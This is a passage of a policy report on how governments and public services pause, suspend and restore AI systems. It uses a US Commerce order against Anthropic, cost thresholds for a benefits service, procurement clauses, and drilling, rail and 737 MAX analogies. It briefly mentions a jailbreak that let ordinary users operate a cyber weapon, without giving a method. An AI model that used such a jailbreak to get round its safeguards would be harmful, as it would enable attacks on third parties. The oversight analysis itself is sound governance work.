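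An appeals court refused to restore the suspension while the case continued. On 12 July the department issued a new one, which it explained much more fully and based on the type of equipment rigs used instead of the depth of the water. It lifted that suspension in October. The judge's decision therefore forced the government to give better reasons but did not prevent it from halting the drilling.

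Perez cites the drilling suspension in discussing disasters that unfold too fast for courts or agencies to assemble the evidence. That speed is the best argument for leniency towards officials in the first days of an emergency. The department could hardly prove which other rigs were safe after a blowout that nobody yet understood. But it could have admitted this and reviewed the suspension as inspectors reported back.

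The order against Anthropic looks vulnerable to similar objections. Commerce used a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries to restrict everyone from Canadian office workers to Anthropic's own researchers. But the drilling suspension failed the ordinary test of whether an agency has acted reasonably, and Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control law from that test. Legion argued mainly that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. If Legion had lost that argument, the judge might never have asked whether a narrower order would have been enough.

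Another problem is that a short halt can end before a court rules, so a right to sue protects people much better against long halts than short ones. The judge in the drilling case ruled 25 days after the suspension began, which is fast for a court, but Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic after 18 days.

### Speed, secrecy and a fair hearing

Defenders of the order to Anthropic can fairly argue that the government could not wait. If a jailbreak really did let ordinary users operate a cyber weapon, attackers could do great harm in a weekend, while a public consultation takes months. Publishing the evidence could also teach more people how to carry out the attack.

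But evidence kept from the public can still be shared with the company. Anthropic had to understand the jailbreak to fix it, and officials could have given it the evidence in confidence on the day of the order. Maldonado compares this with ordinary software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the company time to fix it before taking the matter further. According to Sacks, officials had tried something similar and Anthropic had refused. A written request with a deadline would have shown whether that was true.

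Maldonado wants written notice, a chance to reply and fix the fault, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. She also wants officials to check, before restricting an American model, whether other models already offer the same ability. This test is sensible because a restriction that only moves users to a rival product achieves little. But checking takes time, and a company could delay an urgent order by arguing at length about rival models.

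Rasser proposes the more complete timetable. A new agency, independent by law, would have 72 hours to check a specific claim about a serious threat, and could then impose a temporary restriction. It would have to publish or record its reasons in a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Courts could review the result. The remedies would range from a software fix with extra monitoring, through limited access, to an emergency shutdown.

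Under this timetable, the written decision on Fable 5 might not have been due until mid-July, after Commerce actually restored access, so Rasser's process would not necessarily have ended the case sooner. But it would have required somebody to check Amazon's claim before the shutdown, and a milder remedy might have kept Fable 5 available while Anthropic trained the new classifier.

The automatic lapse is the most useful part of the proposal, because it works even when no customer can afford a lawsuit and no judge is available. An official who wants to keep a system off must produce evidence by a set date. The confirmation step in the benefits protocol works the same way but allows five working days instead of 30, because rechecking a few hundred claims takes less time than investigating a jailbreak.

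Three days is very little time to judge a claim about an advanced model. Rasser replies that the agency would already have tested the model before its release, so it would need to check only the new claim. This assumes the agency has enough staff. CAISI, which he would build the agency around, has about 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that it needs about $84 million a year. He also concedes that the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June order, can currently dismiss CAISI's leaders at will, and he would give them fixed terms instead.

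Both proposals mainly protect the supplier. A hospital or benefits office that used the model would still learn of the order when the service stopped, and would have no part in the negotiations. Lutnick's second letter let named organisations use Mythos 5 again while the wider restriction remained, but that list took two weeks to appear. A government could draw up a similar list in advance, naming the public services that may keep using a model under supervision during an emergency, and ask each to show that it can verify its own users.

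## What a pause costs and how a service restarts

A public service may lose its AI because a government orders the supplier to switch it off, or because the service's own staff find a fault. Either way, the service has to keep running, and how well it runs without the AI depends mostly on what its managers prepared months earlier. Managers also have milder options than switching everything off.

### From extra checks to withdrawal

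| Response | What changes | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| More human checking | Caseworkers check more of the AI's decisions before claimants receive them | Spare staff time |
| Narrower use | The AI stops handling the riskiest cases, such as refusals | A way to switch off one function and send its cases to staff |
| Rollback | The service returns to an earlier version or configuration | The old version, its settings and its test results |
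| Suspension | Staff work without the AI for a time | Trained staff, a tested fallback and conditions for restarting |
| Withdrawal | The department gives up the system for good | Exit terms, its own copy of the records and a replacement |

American car regulators have used both strong and mild responses. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Two months later the federal safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Perez points out that this recall was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and that every car stayed on the road.

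Adding more human checking is the easiest response to start, but it may achieve little. People who check a machine's work tend to accept its answer even when it is wrong. Perez cites a study of 41 human oversight policies, which concluded that people cannot do the checking these policies rely on. Caseworkers would probably catch more mistakes if they decided each claim before seeing the AI's answer, but that takes about as long as working without the AI.

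Rolling back to the previous version is usually the easiest way to fix a bad update. It doesn't fix drift, because the old version will handle new kinds of claim just as badly. It also works only if the department has saved the old version's prompts, settings and filters.

Suspending an AI system mainly requires extra staff. If each claim took a caseworker 45 minutes longer without the AI, the benefits service's 2,000 weekly claims would need 1,500 extra hours, or about 40 more full-time staff. At £750 a week each, they would cost £30,000 a week.

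Few offices have 40 trained caseworkers to spare, so the department would have to arrange in advance to borrow them from other work. It should also rehearse running the whole service by hand. A one-day rehearsal would cost about £6,000, so holding one every quarter would cost less in a year than one week's suspension. Rehearsals would reveal practical problems, such as a form that only the AI system can open.

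### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose each wrong decision costs £400 on average, including the claimant's losses and the work of putting it right. The 100 extra wrong decisions a week in the benefits example then cost £40,000. Suspending the AI prevents them, but the department pays £30,000 a week for the fallback whether or not the fault is real. A pause is therefore worthwhile if

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H

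where p is the probability that the alarm is true, H is the weekly harm from a real fault and C is the extra weekly cost of the fallback. Here C ÷ H is 30,000 ÷ 40,000, so officials should suspend the AI if the alarm is more than 75% likely to be true.

The threshold is this high because suspending the AI over a false alarm wastes more money than ignoring a real fault. A needless suspension wastes £30,000 a week. Ignoring a real fault costs £40,000, which is £10,000 more than suspending the AI would have cost.

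A cheaper fallback or more serious harm lowers the threshold. The second row of the table assumes that one wrong decision in 50 leads to an eviction, which adds £20,000 to the cost of that decision. The third assumes that the AI proposes 500 refusals a week, which caseworkers take over, and that 80 of the 100 extra mistakes are wrong refusals. The fourth assumes that running the old version costs £2,000 a week.

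| Response | Extra cost a week | Harm prevented a week if the alarm is true | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | £30,000 | £40,000 | 75% |
| Full suspension, with some evictions | £30,000 | £80,000 | 38% |
| Caseworkers make all refusals | £7,500 | £32,000 | 23% |
| Rollback | £2,000 | £40,000 | 5% |

For a rollback, what matters is the probability that the fault is real and the update caused it. Even so, a 5% threshold is so low that a service with a usable old version should normally return to it at the first serious alarm after an update.

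Officials should also compare the responses with each other. A full suspension would cost £22,500 a week more than a pause on refusals and prevent only £8,000 more harm. So even if the fault were certain, caseworkers should take over the refusals and let the AI keep helping with approvals.

The chance that an alert is true depends on how common faults are as well as on how accurate the alert is. The eight-error alert described earlier catches this fault in about 55% of the weeks when it is present and gives a false alarm in about 1% of the weeks when it is not. In an ordinary week, if the chance of a fault is one in 20, about 73% of alerts will be true, which is just too few to justify a full suspension. In the week after an update, if one update in ten is bad, the figure is about 85%, which can be enough.

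### Costs outside the calculation

The rule assumes that caseworkers are as accurate as the AI normally is. If they get 5% of claims wrong, perhaps because they are out of practice, suspending a faulty AI prevents only 60 wrong decisions a week, worth £24,000. The fallback costs £30,000, so a full suspension would never be worthwhile. Departments therefore need to measure the accuracy of their fallback as well as their AI.

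It also assumes there are enough caseworkers. Suppose the department finds only 30 of the 40, and they can decide about 1,500 claims a week. After a two-week suspension, 1,000 claims are waiting. If the restarted service can clear 200 of them a week, the queue lasts another five weeks. If each week of waiting costs a claimant £10, delays add £35,000 to the £45,000 spent on staff. The total of £80,000 equals the harm that two weeks of a real fault would have caused, so the suspension would break even only if the alarm were certain to be true.

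The rule adds up costs that fall on different people. The department pays for the fallback from its own budget, while claimants bear most of the cost of wrong refusals. A manager who looks only at the budget will see £30,000 spent and very little in return. £20,000 is also a poor measure of the harm from an eviction, because back pay cannot return a family to its home. Where harm is irreversible, officials could reasonably act on weaker evidence than the formula requires.

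Some costs continue after the pause ends. When the US government halted deepwater drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, Perez reports. A law review article he cites puts the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf coast. Pausing an AI service would do far less damage, but the service's specialists might move to other projects.

### What the contract allows

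A department can roll back to the old version only if its supplier still offers it, and it can investigate a fault only if it can get the logs. Both depend largely on the contract. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's buying, adopted a standard AI clause this autumn. It wrote the clause under M-25-22, a White House budget office memorandum that directed agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

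The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and officials may add it to existing ones. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when a large language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. It would not cover a benefits system that scored claims with an ordinary statistical model. The clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service.

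Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes the terms that matter most to a department that may need to pause.

| Situation | What the contractor must do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces or retires a model | Make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | Access is not guaranteed |
| A change makes the model noticeably worse | Tell the government within seven days of identifying the change | The notice comes afterwards |
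| Another company controls the model's retirement | Pass on that company's notice within five business days | The other company still sets the date |
| The government wants to test the live system | Make best efforts to provide the tools | The government needs its own tests |
| An AI agent has acted | Provide a summary of its recorded steps and sources | It covers only what the system records |

Even 15 days should be enough to compare two versions on a narrow task, but the clause guarantees access to both only until the old one is withdrawn. A department that spends all 30 days testing and switches on the last day will be unable to roll back. It would do better to switch after a week or two, or to negotiate to keep the old version available for some months after the switch.

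The notice of harmful changes is of limited use because a supplier that tests its model on general questions may not discover that the model has become worse at benefits claims. If the supplier took two weeks to find the problem and another week to report it, the service would have made 300 extra wrong decisions. The department's own weekly checks would probably find a fault of this size sooner.

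AI companies can also retire models at short notice. On 30 September, Zava reports, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing service to close on the same day. A department that relied on both would have had to replace its model and its way of testing the replacement at the same time.

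The clause gives the government an unusually broad power to pause. The government may suspend use of a model "at any time", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A June draft allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The final wording is better for an official who has to act on a suspicion, but unlike the draft, it doesn't indicate when a suspension should end.

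Most of the public argument was about a requirement in earlier drafts that contractors follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of that language after critics objected. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the result a significant improvement but thought an official could still use the clause to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the government could still assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she found unclear.

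Their worry also applies to pauses. An official who can suspend a model at any time could do so because its answers are unwelcome, even though its accuracy has not changed. Agencies could reduce this danger by publishing the error rates that would trigger a suspension and recording the reason for each suspension. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, was concerned instead that parts of the clause could discourage firms from selling to the government.

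If the government ends a contract because the supplier has failed, the supplier pays decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the order's value. The supplier must also delete government data and any custom versions of the model, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. After a failure, the department should immediately tell the supplier in writing to keep the logs and the old model, because it may need them to work out which claimants it wrongly refused.

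**Relational contracts.** In *Government AI adoption*, van Lier, a research fellow at Oxford University's Government Outcomes Lab, argues that highly specified contracts create an "illusion of accountability" because they are meant to control risks that nobody can foresee. He favours "formal-relational" contracts, which set out how the two sides will share information, make decisions and adapt the work as they learn.

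This approach could help with repairs, because a supplier that expects a joint investigation may report a problem sooner than one that expects a penalty. But van Lier draws on experience in areas such as defence and homelessness, and says only that the approach would probably suit AI as well. It also works badly in emergencies, when a duty officer who has until five o'clock to decide needs a clear right to suspend the system without first meeting the supplier to discuss shared goals. Governments can combine fixed rights to pause the system, test it and see its logs with a more flexible agreement about what happens next.

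### How long it takes to replace a supplier

Leaving a supplier can take much longer than switching off its model. Early in 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. There seems to be no public record of when civilian agencies changed models, which would have shown how quickly ordinary offices can do so.

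Some may never have finished. Capture Corner, an anonymous brief for contractors, reports that GSA put Anthropic back on civilian purchasing lists on 3 April after a court injunction, but this is weak evidence because the brief is anonymous. Analysts at the National Security Agency were certainly using Mythos 5 by June.

The best available figure is still the roughly seven months the Pentagon needed to move its classified work. If the benefits service took as long, running its fallback would cost about £900,000, while leaving the faulty AI on would do about £1.2 million of harm. The department could avoid most of either cost by testing a second supplier's model on its own benefit claims every few months, so that it always had an alternative.

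### Stopping without making things worse

Stopping a system the wrong way can make it dangerous. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure.

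Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure slowly leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

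The firefighters followed their instructions, which didn't cover what the locomotive was still doing while parked. A benefits service could fail in a similar way. Suppose its payment system automatically ends a family's benefit if it isn't reviewed within 28 days, and the AI normally does the reviews. If staff switch off the AI but leave the payment system running, families will start losing benefits about a month later, even though nobody decided that they should.

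Before any pause, the department should therefore list everything that depends on the AI and decide what each part will do without it. In this case, payments should continue until a caseworker has done the review. AI agents need particular care because, as Perez points out, an agent may already have scheduled tasks and sent instructions that remain in force after it stops.

The timing of a pause also matters. When a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern British train between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver may continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. Similarly, a benefits office could let the AI finish the day's approvals if stopping immediately would leave payments half processed.

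People also need to know that somebody has responded. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm and saw little or no reaction, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. Claimants who hear nothing during a pause are not in that kind of danger, but many will phone or apply again, which makes the queue longer.

### Returning to service

The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a regulator can stop a system in an emergency and later return it to service safely. In March 2019, after a second fatal crash, China, Europe and the United States grounded the aircraft within three days of one another, before anyone had established the cause. The table lists the stages Perez identifies alongside a possible sequence for the benefits service.

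| Stage | 737 MAX | Benefits service |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Two crashes | Eight errors in 100 checked decisions |
| Halt | Regulators ground every aircraft of the type | The manager or duty officer pauses all or part of the AI |
| Investigation | Experts examine flight-control software, a sensor, the pilots' role and the certification process | Staff rerun the test set and look for changes in the model and the claims |
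| Fix | New software and pilot training | An older version, new settings or another model |
| Validation | The regulator reviews the changes and recertifies the aircraft | Someone outside the repair team tests the system |
| Conditional return | Each aircraft must have the listed corrections before it flies | The AI handles a small share of claims first |

The American regulator lifted its order grounding the 737 MAX in November 2020, after 20 months. Airlines could fly the aircraft again once they had made the required corrections. The regulator had never set a date for the aircraft's return or made it depend on the end of the accident investigation. It had used the same approach in 2013, when airlines had to modify the batteries of their grounded Boeing 787s before flying them.

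Once the review body has confirmed a fault, the AI should stay off until somebody shows that the repair works. The escalation protocol lets the AI restart if the review body fails to meet within five days, but that rule covers only the first pause, which rests on a single alarm that may be false.

A suspension makes that test easier. Caseworkers are already deciding every claim by hand, so the repaired AI can process the same claims without its answers reaching claimants. Staff can limit their review to the claims on which the AI and the caseworker disagree, as they do when comparing two versions, though they will miss any mistakes that both make.

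If the results are good, the AI could decide 200 real claims in its first week back, while staff check all of them. Staff would expect to find six mistakes at the normal error rate and 16 at the faulty rate. If the pass mark were ten mistakes or fewer, a sound system would fail about 4% of the time and a faulty one would pass about 7% of the time. If the repair had not worked, the trial would cause about ten extra wrong decisions before anyone corrected them, compared with 100 in a full restart. A supplier's repair can also change other behaviour, as Anthropic's new classifier did when Fable 5 returned, so staff should look for new kinds of mistake as well as the old one.

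The comparison with aircraft fails in two ways. An airline can often put passengers on another type of plane, but a benefits claimant cannot go to another department. The regulator's main task also ends when an aircraft returns to service, whereas a benefits service still has to correct wrong refusals after it restarts. Staff should begin correcting them during the pause.

Boeing's engineers could change a known piece of software and explain why the change removed the danger, but usually nobody can point to the faulty part of a large language model. A test can show that mistakes have become rarer on the claims that staff checked, but not that the cause is gone. Regulators also had 20 months in which only the repairs changed the aircraft's design. In that time, a supplier working at Anthropic's recent pace would release about eight new versions, and might withdraw the faulty one before anyone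 finished investigating it.
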